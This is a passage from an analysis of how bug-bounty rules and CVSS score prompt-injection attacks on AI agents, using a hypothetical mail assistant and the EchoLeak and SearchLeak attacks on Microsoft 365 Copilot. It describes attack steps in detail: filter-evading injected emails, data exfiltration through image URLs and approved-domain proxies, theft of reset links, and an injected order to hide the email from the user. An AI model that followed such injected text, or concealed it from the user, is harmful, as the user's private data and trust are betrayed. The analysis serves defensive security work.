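Of all these rules, those of the bounty platform Bugcrowd come closest to rating an attack by how much the attacker controls. Bugcrowd grades flaws from P1, the most serious, to P5. Its taxonomy for AI applications rates remote code execution P1 if it is a "full system compromise" and P2 if it is confined to a sandboxed container. This follows the distinction between compromise of the host and compromise of the agent. Taking over a coding agent without escaping its sandbox is therefore P2, unless the attacker also does something else that qualifies as P1, such as leaking a secret key or leaking one customer organisation's personal data to another.

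These grades come from version 1.17 of the taxonomy, dated August 2025, which Docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*, a third-party software package, reproduces in full. According to Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026), version 1.18 followed in March 2026 and added suggested CVSS ratings for customers who want them. The entry lists no changes to the AI grades.

When Bugcrowd first added language models to the taxonomy in December 2023, it rated prompt injection P1 whatever the consequence, and its definition included jailbreaks that use role-play to make a chatbot misbehave. It rated "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its developers intended, only P2. A jailbreak that merely made a chatbot rude could therefore get a higher baseline rating than an agent with dangerous permissions. Bugcrowd (2025) still listed both ratings in March 2025, but by August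 it had replaced the general entries with more specific ones.

The new version also has gaps. Its only entry under prompt injection is the leak of a system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model), graded P2. Microsoft doesn't consider such a leak a vulnerability. No entry in the AI category covers an agent that sends a message or deletes a file on an attacker's orders without leaking data or running code. A triager would have to borrow a grade from another part of the taxonomy, such as the section on broken access control.

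0DIN similarly rates sandboxed code as medium impact and arbitrary commands as high. Both rules are useful for agents that can run code, but the mail assistant has no terminal. An attacker could use all three of its tools at will, reading everything and writing to anyone as the user, without coming near "full system compromise".

OpenAI (2026) describes which attacks its Safety Bug Bounty covers, but doesn't define critical or high severity. The program includes attacks in which a third party's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. The finder must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. Like Microsoft, OpenAI puts data theft and harmful actions in the same category, and it doesn't say how complete the hijack must be.

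### The same email under each rule

The table below applies the rules to the original attack on the mail assistant, which steals files containing bank details. In the second version, the malicious instructions are on a web page that the assistant reads only after the user clicks a link in the email. Microsoft covers prompt injection in its AI table, so its rule for online services is included only for comparison.

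| Rule | No click | One click on a link | What decides | Control mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, AI systems | Critical | Important | Interaction | None |
| Microsoft, online services | Critical, if the bank details count as payment or customer data | Probably still critical | Sensitivity of the data | Raised privileges, code execution |
| 0DIN | Read violation, medium impact, high for delivery; up to $5,000 | Same, but medium or low for delivery | Four factors, with no formula | Code or command execution |
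| Google | Theft of sensitive data; up to $15,000 in a flagship product | Same | Type of harm and product | None |
| Bugcrowd | P1, if it counts as a leak of personal data between customers | Same | Type of harm | Full system compromise |
| OpenAI | In scope, no severity given | Same | Harmful action or leak | A hijack, of unstated extent |

Only Microsoft's AI rule changes the rating because of the click. Under 0DIN's rubric, the click could lower the payment, but the amount is a matter of judgement. The reason for the click also matters. A click out of habit looks like a passive trigger, while a click made because the attacker posed as a supplier with an overdue invoice looks like active deception.

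Suppose the assistant could also delete files, and the email made it delete a contract instead of stealing anything. Google's maximum reward would rise to $20,000 and 0DIN's to $7,500. The attack would still be critical under Microsoft's rules if Microsoft considers deletion a privileged action, a term the table doesn't define. Bugcrowd's AI category would have no obvious place for it.

Letting the attacker choose any tool call wouldn't clearly raise the severity rating under any of these rules if the demonstrated harm stayed the same. Someone who has found a way to fully control the assistant would do better to demonstrate the worst harm that control allows, such as reading a password from the user's files, than to show that the attack works with every tool.

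### Should one click lower the rating?

The best argument for Microsoft's approach is that an attack that spreads itself can be far less serious if it needs a click. Suppose a malicious email makes each infected assistant write to ten other people who use the same assistant. If the attack needs no click and always works, each infection causes ten more. If every recipient has to follow a link first and only 8% do, each infection causes 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. The email worm Morris II shows that an attack can spread this way without a click.

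Requiring a click also gives defenders a chance to stop the attack, because a mail filter may block the link or the recipient may find it suspicious and delete the message. Triagers can also check fairly easily whether a click is needed. Two who reproduce an attack will usually agree on whether they had to click, but may well disagree about how sensitive a file is or what else the attacker could have done. A vendor handling thousands of reports has good reason to prefer a test that triagers can apply consistently.

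The argument about worms doesn't apply to most thefts. An injection that only steals one user's files doesn't spread, and the victim's loss is the same whether or not the attack needed a click. Strictly, then, the click belongs under likelihood rather than severity. Microsoft deliberately combines the two, which is defensible for a single label that has to guide repairs. But a customer who reads "important" can't tell whether the harm is smaller or the attack is just a little harder to carry out.

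Requiring the victim to click a link offers little protection against an attacker who can send a lot of email. If 5% of a thousand recipients follow the link, the attacker gets into fifty mailboxes. An attacker targeting one finance director can keep sending messages until one works.

Clicking a link probably doesn't show acceptance of risk either. Someone who opens a web page in an ordinary browser can reasonably expect that the page won't read their email. If an agent with access to the inbox also reads the page, that expectation is wrong, and nothing about the link reveals this. The agent may also follow the link itself during a task, so an attack that once needed a person's click could become zero-click when the vendor adds a browsing feature, even though the injection hasn't changed.

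The older Windows rule handles this better, because routine clicks don't affect the rating, which drops only if the user had to go out of their way or get past a prompt. But Microsoft says the important level for Windows client software doesn't account for the quality of the prompt or the chance that a user will click through it, which is a weakness for agents. A box that reads "Allow the assistant to continue?" would lower the rating as much as one that shows the attacker's address and the files about to be sent.

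For agents, a fairer rule would lower the severity only if the user saw the harmful action and could have stopped it. For example, the mail assistant could show the recipient and contents of each outgoing message and send nothing without approval. An attack would then succeed only if the user approved the theft itself, which is a much better reason for a lower rating than a click on a link.

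## How does the standard scoring system, CVSS, score a hijacked agent?

A CVSS rater records both whether the attack needs a click from the user, which decides the rating in Microsoft's AI table, and what harm it does, which decides the rating under most of the bounty rules. A formula then combines them into a score, but the score still depends on the rater's judgement. In the older of the two current versions, the theft through the mail assistant can score anywhere from 6.5 (medium) to 9.3 (critical), depending mostly on whether the rater treats the user's mailbox as a separate system from the assistant and whether they count asking for a summary as user interaction.

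FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident response teams, owns CVSS. It released version 4.0 in November 2023, but the National Vulnerability Database still supports version 3.1 as well. In both versions, vendors usually publish the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case and leaves out anything specific to one customer. Customers can then adjust it for their own setup.

### Scoring the theft in version 3.1

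A base score combines exploitability, which reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw, with impact, which reflects what the victim loses. The rater picks a value for each metric, and each value has a fixed weight.

| Metric | Value for the theft | Weight | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: the attacker can send the email from anywhere | 0.85 | Local 0.55 |
| Attack complexity | Low: the attacker can expect repeatable success | 0.77 | High 0.44 |
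| Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 | Low 0.62, or 0.68 if the scope changes |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality loss | High: the attacker gets bank details | 0.56 | Low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity loss | None at first, then low | 0, then 0.22 | High 0.56 |
| Availability loss | None | 0 | Low 0.22, high 0.56 |

The rater also decides whether the "scope" changes. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines this in terms of a security authority, meaning a mechanism such as an application or operating system that controls access to resources. The scope changes if a flaw in one component affects another component under a different authority. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the National Vulnerability Database, gives the formula:

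- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × interaction
- Combined loss, L = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × L
- Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵
- Score = exploitability + impact, multiplied by 1.08 if the scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

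If there is no impact, the score is 0. The mail assistant's score builds up as follows.

1. **Confidentiality loss on one system.** Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The total is 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5, a high score.
2. **The mailbox as a separate system.** The scope changes, and impact becomes 3.993. The score is 1.08 × (3.887 + 3.993) = 8.510, which rounds up to 8.6.
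3. **A low integrity loss as well.** L is now 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, and impact is 4.717. The score is 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3, a critical score.
4. **One click.** Exploitability drops to 2.835. The score is 1.08 × (2.835 + 4.717) = 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2.

The theft is rated critical only with both the scope change and the integrity loss. With the integrity loss but no scope change, it scores 8.2. Integrity is arguably lost because the assistant sends a message the user never wrote and then leaves it out of its summary to the user. A sceptical rater could reply that the message is simply how the files got out, and that the confidentiality metric already covers their loss. That rater would count only the scope change and score the theft 8.6.

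### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) removes the scope metric. Instead, the rater records the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent" systems the attack affects. User interaction is rated none, passive or active.

CVSS now takes its scores from a lookup table instead of multiplying weights. To build the table, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity, had experts compare representative combinations, and used the comparisons to give each set a score. The calculator looks up the score for the flaw's set and deducts a small amount if the flaw is milder than the worst in that set. Debian's *constants4.py*, part of an open-source calculator, reproduces the lookup table.

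A flaw that causes a high confidentiality loss on one system and nothing else belongs to a set with a score of 8.8. The worst flaws in that set also cause other losses, and this one is three steps below them on an eight-step scale. The next set down on that scale scores 0.8 less, so the deduction starts as 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.3. The calculator then averages the deduction over the four groups of metrics that have a lower set, which reduces it to 0.075. Subtracting this from 8.8 gives 8.725, which rounds to 8.7.

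The same method gives the other version 4.0 scores below.

| What the rater records | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| High confidentiality loss on one system | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| The same loss, but only on a separate system | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| High confidentiality loss on both systems | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| A low integrity loss on both as well | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| The same, with user interaction | 8.2 | 8.4 if passive, 8.3 if active |

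Recording the loss in a separate mailbox instead of in the assistant raises the score by 1.1 in version 3.1 but lowers it by 1.0 in version 4.0. The version 3.1 formula raises the score when damage crosses a boundary, while the version 4.0 lookup table gives less weight to damage outside the vulnerable system. In version 4.0, the theft is critical only if the rater records a serious loss in both the assistant and the mailbox. The low integrity loss, which decided the rating in version 3.1, doesn't change the rounded score in version 4.0.

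The privileges metric can also decide whether the rating is critical or high. In version 4.0, an attack that causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability on one system, with no effect elsewhere, scores 9.3 (critical) if the attacker needs no privileges. Changing only the privileges metric to low reduces the score to 8.7 (high). In version 3.1, the same change reduces it from 9.8 to 8.8.

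When an agent reads material from registered users, such as customers' support tickets, an attacker who needs an existing customer's account needs low privileges. But FIRST generally doesn't count an account as a required privilege if attackers can create it themselves as part of the attack, so open registration could return the flaw's score to 9.3. FIRST also has raters count only what the attacker gains beyond their existing access. If a customer tricks the support agent into showing them their own ticket, the score is therefore zero.

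### Where the vulnerable system ends

A rater could treat the vulnerable system as the model, the agent, or the agent plus the accounts it uses. For scoring, FIRST defines a system as computing logic with "a coherent function and set of security policies", and includes any product that serves a purpose from the consumer's point of view.

The model is a poor choice for the vulnerable system because a leak of the user's mail doesn't harm the model. All the damage would count as damage to subsequent systems, and the version 4.0 base score could never exceed 7.9, even if the attacker could read, alter and delete everything in the mailbox. FIRST's definition points to the agent, because the customer uses a mail assistant that includes the model as a component.

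It is harder to decide whether the mailbox and the assistant are separate systems. FIRST treats two systems as one if one exists only to serve the other, and its example is a database that only a smart speaker uses. The mailbox does not meet this condition, because the user also opens it with an ordinary mail program. So if an outside company supplies the assistant, the mailbox is a separate system. But if the mail provider built the assistant into its own service, customers probably see a single product, and the rater has good reason to score a single system.

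In version 3.1, with the low integrity loss included, the built-in assistant would score 8.2 and the outside company's assistant 9.3, even though the same email steals the same files in both cases. The ratings differ because of how the companies have divided up the product, a division the victim may not know about.

A rater using version 4.0 must also decide whether one stolen file can count as a loss on both systems. The file belongs to the mailbox, but the assistant has also copied it into its prompt, so each system arguably failed to protect it. Counting it twice raises the score from 7.7 to 9.2. This would be easier to justify if the attacker also took something that only the assistant held, such as the user's earlier conversations with it. Otherwise, the score rises without any further harm to the victim.

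There is a similar disagreement about scope in version 3.1. FIRST asks only whether the flaw affects a component under a different security authority. An independent mail service has its own authority, so a literal reading favours a scope change for an outside company's assistant. The opposing argument is that the attack broke no boundary, because the assistant had permission to read the mail and the server admitted no one it should have kept out.

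Raters had trouble with these boundaries before agents existed. FIRST rewrote its explanation of scope for clarity in version 3.1, then dropped the metric in version 4.0. Its replacement has also caused confusion. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum post from the open-source wiki project XWiki, the writer asks how to score cross-site scripting, where FIRST's guide treats the victim's browser as a subsequent system. The writer couldn't see how the attack harmed the browser itself, since browsers already isolate websites from one another.

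### Whether asking for a summary is user interaction

The attack on the mail assistant is zero-click, but that doesn't settle the CVSS value. In both versions, the rater must decide whether the attacker can exploit the flaw at will or needs another user, or a "user-initiated process", to take part. The assistant reads the hostile email only after the user asks for a summary, which is a process the user starts.

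Version 4.0 has a "passive" value for user interaction, which fits this case. FIRST describes passive interaction as limited and involuntary, and says the user doesn't have to work against the system's protections. One of its examples is using a website that an attacker has altered to show malicious content. Asking the mail assistant for a summary should count as passive too, because the user, like the website's visitor, would have done it anyway.

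On this reading, the theft scores 8.4 instead of 9.2 in version 4.0, and 8.2 instead of 9.3 in version 3.1. Many attacks that vendors advertise as zero-click would then be rated high. But if an assistant processes each message as it arrives, the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone, so "none" is the right value for user interaction. The right value is less clear for a summary that runs automatically every morning. The user set it up, perhaps months ago, but the attacker can now rely on it, so "none" seems the better choice there too.

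0DIN's rules give the opposite answer for the ordinary request, because they count an attack as zero-click when the user has only told the agent to review something. Neither answer is unreasonable, but a rater who sees "zero-click" in a bounty report and enters "none" for user interaction in CVSS may be mixing two definitions.

Clicking a link probably counts as active interaction in version 4.0. FIRST uses that value for specific, conscious steps, and its examples include reflected cross-site scripting, which often starts with a specially made link. On that reading, the theft scores 8.3 when it needs a click, only 0.1 lower than when it needs a routine request. Microsoft's AI table could put the same two attacks in different bands.

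Accepting a security warning also counts as active interaction, even if the warning reveals little. Microsoft's Windows rules have the same weakness, but a poor warning lowers a CVSS 4.0 score only slightly.

User interaction matters more when the only impact is a loss of confidentiality on one system. In version 3.1, requiring it lowers the score from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium). In version 4.0, the score falls from 8.7 (high) to 7.1 (still high) if the interaction is passive, and to 6.9 (medium) if it is active.

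### What a free choice of tool calls adds

CVSS can give a higher rating when an attacker can choose any tool call, which none of the vendor and bounty rules clearly does. FIRST defines a low confidentiality loss partly as one where the attacker can't control what they obtain, and a low integrity loss partly as one where they can't control the consequences of a change. An attacker who can search for any file and send any message as the user has both kinds of control, so a rater can justify "high" for each.

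| Outcome on one system | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends one harmless private file, with no interaction | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker can read everything and send anything, with no interaction | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| The same control, after one click | 8.1 | 8.5 |

CVSS avoids an odd result that Microsoft's AI table can produce, where zero-click theft of a trivial file ranks above one-click control of the whole assistant. If the mailbox is a separate system from the assistant and the attacker has the same control over both, the one-click attack scores 9.3 in either version of CVSS, which is critical even though the attack needs a click.

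The confidentiality rating alone isn't always enough to tell how much control an attacker has, because FIRST also allows "high" when the attacker gets only some restricted information but disclosing it has a direct, serious impact. A fixed call that leaks an administrator's password therefore gets the same rating as free access to every file. For the mail assistant, integrity is a better guide to the attacker's control, because sending one fixed message is very different from writing anything to anyone.

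The rater also needs enough detail to choose between high and low. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026), which compares the security company's ratings with NIST's, includes a flaw that the company rated as causing no confidentiality loss and low integrity loss. NIST's analysts rated both losses "high" because the record listed no limiting factors. So an advisory that says only that an attacker can "hijack the assistant" could get a higher score than one that explains which calls the attacker can trigger.

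A base score also reflects little of an attack's scale. FIRST treats the number of customers affected and the money lost as outside the scope of CVSS. Version 4.0 has two optional metrics related to scale, but neither changes the score. One, called value density, distinguishes an attack on a single email client from one on a central email server. The other records whether an attacker can automate the attack across many targets, as a worm does.

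### When the attack works only sometimes

The two versions differ on an email that hijacks the assistant one time in ten. In version 3.1, attack complexity is high if the attacker can't succeed at will and must make some measurable effort first. FIRST's example is repeating an attack until it wins a race condition, a flaw that depends on timing. If the rater therefore rates the unreliable email's complexity as high, the score for the theft falls from 9.3 to 7.5.

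In version 4.0, the number of attempts doesn't affect attack complexity. It falls under a new metric, attack requirements, which covers conditions the attacker doesn't fully control and attacks that may need several launches against one target. This metric fits a model's variable responses well, but applying it lowers the score only from 9.2 to 9.0, so the theft remains critical.

Attack complexity still applies in version 4.0 if the attacker has to get past a security measure, such as a filter that looks for injections. An attack that must evade a filter and works only some of the time also scores 9.0, because the lookup table has only two levels for these metrics combined. Neither version has a metric for the success rate. Even a rater who has tested an email a thousand times must choose between two values, and the specifications give no cutoff percentage.

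### Studies of CVSS scores for injections

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores than these. A language model reviewed 100 agent skills (installable folders of instructions and scripts), 78 of them malicious and 22 harmless. The 19 skills in the prompt injection category had a mean CVSS 4.0 score of 3.57, which is low. Skills that poisoned an agent's memory averaged 4.54, and those that exposed data averaged only 1.84.

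Each score rated a malicious skill, not a flaw in an agent that an outsider could exploit. The model read the skill's text and code and chose the metric values, and a standard calculator computed the score. The model never ran a skill, so it had to infer the damage. The researchers set the attack vector to network and the attack complexity to low for every skill.

The average of 3.57 seems surprisingly low given those fixed values. In version 4.0, a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges, user interaction or special conditions has a base score of at least 6.9 if it does any damage. The average is far lower, so the model must often have recorded no damage, some obstacle to the attack, or little evidence of exploitation. The mean therefore isn't a typical score for attacks like the one on the mail assistant.

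The model also rated exploit maturity, which FIRST treats as a separate adjustment for how far attackers have got in exploiting a flaw. This means 3.57 is not strictly a base score, although Hossain and colleagues call it one. The model rated exploit maturity as "attacked" for windows-control, a skill that automates the Windows desktop, and the skill scored 10.0. FIRST reserves "attacked" for flaws with reported attacks or with tools that make attacks easier, which is hard to establish by reading a skill. ClawHub, the marketplace that offers windows-control, had rated it only "suspicious", with medium confidence.

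The share of skills flagged as vulnerable also varies with the reviewing model, from 35% to 95% across four models on the same 100 skills.

Hossain and colleagues argue that CVSS misses dangers that lie in instructions, because it has no metric for how easily text can redirect an agent. They propose a second score, the Skill Agentic Risk Score, built from five ratings between 0 and 3:

- how easily someone can redirect the skill, with a weight of 2
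- how sensitive its data is, with a weight of 1.5
- how hard its actions are to undo, with a weight of 1.5
- how far the harm can spread, with a weight of 2
- how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills, with a weight of 2

Dividing the weighted sum by 2.7 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 10. The average ratings for the prompt injection skills give a score of about 5.7, which is medium. But the same model supplied the inputs for both scores, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. They had no record of actual harm to compare the results with, so the gap shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one better reflects severity.

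Another criticism is that CVSS scores for attacks on language models are too similar. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites earlier work by Bahar and Wazan, who found this problem in version 3.1 when raters scored such attacks one at a time. The formula helps explain why. Any network attack with low complexity, no privileges and no interaction has an exploitability of 3.887, whether the attacker needs one sentence or a month of experiments. The scores of such attacks can then differ only because of scope and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

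Nagaraja and Bahsi propose scoring whole attack paths instead. They modelled a healthcare assistant and drew a tree of the steps an attacker could take towards each of three goals, such as leaking patient records. In one path, the attacker takes over the channel that carries prompts and then injects instructions. Each step gets a CVSS exploitability score, and the impact depends on the final goal. Mapping the attack on the mail assistant this way would show that blocking outgoing mail stops the theft even if the model obeys the email.

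The scores for these paths rest on assumptions, because many attacks on language models have no catalogued flaw to take values from. The method also measures how feasible an attack is, so it's more useful for choosing defences than for deciding whether the resulting harm is high or critical.

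## When is stealing data enough for a critical rating?

Under both Microsoft's AI table and CVSS, data theft can be critical even if the attacker doesn't control the whole agent. The rating depends more on whose data the attacker gets, how sensitive it is, and what the attacker can do with it afterwards. For example, an agent can leak a password through a single web request without the attacker choosing a tool.

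### The lethal trifecta

For an attacker to steal data through an agent, the agent must have access to private data, read content that the attacker can influence, and have some way to send information out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that attackers can easily trick an agent that combines all three. Newer models resist such tricks more often than those of June 2025, when he wrote this, but the three conditions still determine whether a theft is possible. The mail assistant meets them with just two tools. Its inbox holds both the user's private mail and anything a stranger sends, and its mail tool can send information out.

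The easiest condition to overlook is a way for the agent to send data to the attacker. Willison points out that any web request can do this, including one that loads an image, and so can a link for the user to click. The attacker has the agent add the stolen text to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. The server logs every requested address, so the attacker can read the text in the log even if no page exists at that address. The agent can also send data through a browsing tool. In a demonstration by PromptArmor, which Willison includes in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a web page with instructions in tiny type made Google's coding tool Antigravity collect credentials and deliver them by visiting a malicious site.

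An attacker doesn't always need a server to receive stolen data. Willison describes a GitHub tool that let an agent read public issues and private repositories, and propose code changes. An attacker could post an issue instructing the agent to copy private data into a proposed change, then read the data there.

According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed data-theft flaws by blocking the route that carries the data to the attacker. The model may still follow the injected instructions, but the attacker no longer receives anything. A rater therefore has to examine the software around the model as well as the model's behaviour.

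### EchoLeak and the single request

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and disclosed it in June, with no evidence that anyone had exploited it (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Copilot answered questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chat messages and adding them to the prompt. It couldn't send email, so the attack on the mail assistant would have failed here.

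Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the researchers got the data out anyway:

1. They sent the victim an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's injection filter let it through.
2. The email repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many topics.
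3. Once in the prompt, the instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address.
4. Copilot included the address in its answer as the source of an image. Microsoft's software removed outside links and images written in the usual notation but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line.
5. The user's browser tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved domains, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list and would fetch any address passed to it. The service then requested the attacker's address, with the data in it.

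The attacker controlled only text in Copilot's reply and never chose a tool call. Altering an answer is the lowest level of control, but it was enough to steal data here because the browser turned that text into an outgoing request.

The researchers had first found two versions that needed the user to act. One required clicking a link, and the other loaded an image through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. All three versions could take the same data. Under Microsoft's interaction rule, the first two would be rated important and the third critical, because in the third the Teams service forwarded the request without any action from the user.

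### Why EchoLeak has two scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.3 (critical), while NIST's analysts gave it 7.5 (high) in the National Vulnerability Database. According to the record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, they agreed on how easy the attack was and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Microsoft also recorded a scope change and a low integrity loss, but NIST's analysts recorded neither. As with the theft through the mail assistant, the score is critical only with both the scope change and the integrity loss.

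The record gives no reasons, but NIST's comments on later Microsoft flaws suggest some. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/18/2026* (2026), the analysts reject several scope changes because they found no sign that an attack crossed a security boundary. They also reject some integrity losses because they could not identify any. EchoLeak's official one-sentence description mentions only that an attacker can disclose information over a network. An analyst working from that sentence would have had no basis for adding a scope change or an integrity loss.

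Microsoft could reasonably count an integrity loss, because the attacker changed Copilot's answer and told it never to mention the hostile email, so the reply concealed its source. The scope change is harder to justify, because Microsoft supplies both Copilot and the mail service. Without the scope change, the score is 8.2, which is rated high rather than critical.

Both raters entered "none" for user interaction, even though Copilot would retrieve the email only after the user asked it something. They evidently didn't count an ordinary request as interaction.

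CISA, using SSVC, classed EchoLeak's technical impact as total, which seems too high. The attack could reach the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved for the user's question, and details such as the user's name. This data could be very sensitive, but it wasn't everything in the user's account, and the attacker couldn't make Copilot run further searches.

### What makes a theft worse

The rating depends first on whose data the attacker can read. Microsoft treats theft between customer organisations as worse than theft within one. Its rules for online services rate an injection critical if it raises the attacker's privileges in another organisation's part of the service, and important if it does so in the attacker's own. The sender of the EchoLeak email needed no account at the victim's company, although only employees could use the company's Copilot.

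The amount of stolen data matters most when the data concerns many people, because each additional record can mean another victim. For secrets, the amount is a poor measure of the harm. A web address can hold only a limited amount of text, but a password easily fits, so a rater shouldn't assume that the loss is small because only a few dozen characters were stolen.

The sensitivity of the data in an assistant's context often depends on what the user has just asked. The context may contain documents worth millions to a competitor after a question about a planned acquisition, and only a canteen menu an hour later. The attacker in EchoLeak couldn't control what the context contained, but could improve the odds by waiting for many questions and having the model pick out the most sensitive item each time. The attacker therefore didn't need to know what data the company had.

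An attacker who can choose which data to steal is more dangerous still. Suppose one injection makes the mail assistant leak whichever email the user is reading, and another lets the attacker search the entire mailbox. The second attacker could find a particular contract or a password reset link that arrived a minute ago. The first injection deserves a critical rating only if the emails it exposes are likely to be very sensitive, or if the attacker can repeat the attack until it exposes one that is.

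Exposed data counts toward a critical rating only if it reaches the attacker. If an injection makes the assistant display the user's salary in the user's own window, the attacker learns nothing. The user may be confused or alarmed, but could already look up the salary. The attacker could learn the salary if other people can see the window, or if the assistant saves its answer in a shared document that the attacker can open. A link that would send the salary to the attacker is an intermediate case, because the user has to click it first.

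### From reading to writing

Stolen credentials can give an attacker access that the agent never had. Suppose an assistant can read mail but can't send or delete anything, and its answers can load images. An attacker asks an online shop to reset the victim's password. The shop emails a reset link to the victim, the assistant leaks the link through an image request, and the attacker uses it to set a new password. The attacker can now place orders and change the delivery address.

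Willison's example uses an assistant with more tools. An email contains instructions to forward the user's password reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. Deleting them would make an account takeover harder to notice, but isn't necessary for it.

Credentials differ in what they allow. A password reset link may be enough by itself to take over an account, but it usually expires soon and works once. A code for two-step login is useless unless the attacker also has the password. An access token often works immediately, sometimes for months, and a token held by a coding agent may give access to systems that many other people depend on. A rater should ask what the credential gives access to, how long it lasts and what else the attacker would need.

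### SearchLeak, critical after one click

SearchLeak, a second attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, targeted its search service for businesses. Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, described it in *SearchLeak*, published on June 15, 2026. The attack began with a link to Microsoft's own website that contained a prompt in the part of the address meant for search terms. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. It searched the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image.

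Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but applied it only after Copilot finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. As in EchoLeak, the request went through an approved Microsoft service, this time Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address. In the demonstration, the attacker's server received a title containing a security code.

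Because the attacker wrote the whole prompt, they could make Copilot search anything the victim could, including mail, meeting notes and company files. This is much more control than EchoLeak gave the attacker, and it is close to full compromise for an agent whose main ability is searching. Varonis adds that the security codes and reset links in a mailbox could let the attacker take over accounts.

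Microsoft nevertheless gave SearchLeak a far lower CVSS score than EchoLeak. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels SearchLeak critical on the company's own scale but scores it 6.5, which is medium. CISA's assessment of SearchLeak, reproduced in *CVE-2026-42824*, is also lower than the one it gave EchoLeak.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim does | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Clicks a link |
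| What the attacker can reach | Data in Copilot's context | Anything the victim can search |
| Microsoft's CVSS 3.1 score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Scope and integrity, according to Microsoft | Scope changed, low integrity loss | Scope unchanged, no integrity loss |
| NIST's CVSS 3.1 score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| CISA: technical impact | Total | Partial |
| CISA: can an attacker automate it? | Yes | No |

The click explains only about one point of the difference between Microsoft's scores. The rest comes from the scope change and integrity loss, which Microsoft counted for EchoLeak but not for SearchLeak. It's hard to see why, since both attacks altered Copilot's output and sent data out through another Microsoft service. SearchLeak would have scored 8.2 if Microsoft had rated it the same way as EchoLeak on those two metrics. CISA's ratings of technical impact also look reversed, because SearchLeak gave the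 attacker wider reach.

NIST gave the two flaws the same score because its analysts recorded no user interaction for SearchLeak, with the explanation "User Interaction not identified". The official description doesn't mention a click, and the history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that they scored the flaw on June 8, a week before Varonis explained the attack. NIST's 7.5 is therefore too high on this metric, and Microsoft's 6.5 better reflects how the attack worked.

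Raters could still score SearchLeak much higher or lower. It scores 9.3 if the rater counts account takeover as a high integrity loss on other systems, or 5.3 if the rater instead treats the race between the browser and the safeguard as high attack complexity, as NIST's analysts did for some other race conditions. The lower score seems less fair, since Varonis doesn't describe needing repeated attempts. The higher score depends on which credentials the mailbox contains and whether they are enough to get into an account.

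### Does SearchLeak fit Microsoft's rule?

SearchLeak's critical rating doesn't fit Microsoft's published rule for AI systems, under which data theft that takes one or more clicks is rated "important". It may fit the company's rules for online services, where one example of a critical flaw is an attacker tampering with a request parameter to expose another organisation's data. SearchLeak used a request parameter in much this way, and the example includes no exemption for attacks that need a click. But someone who finds a prompt injection would reasonably expect the AI rule to apply.

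Microsoft may also have used its discretion under the AI table and decided that requiring a click offered little protection. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a cautious user would have had less reason to distrust it, and Varonis notes that ordinary phishing filters wouldn't block it.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists another Copilot disclosure flaw, from March, that Microsoft labelled critical even though it required user interaction and scored only 5.3. The listing doesn't describe the interaction, which may have been just an ordinary request to Copilot, so SearchLeak is the clearer exception.

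Microsoft's publication policy makes it hard to tell how common these exceptions are. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft committed to issuing CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything, but it made no such commitment for flaws rated important. According to SearchLeak's record, which refers to this policy, customers have nothing to install. Microsoft may have rated other one-click thefts important, as its table prescribes, and fixed them without publishing a record.

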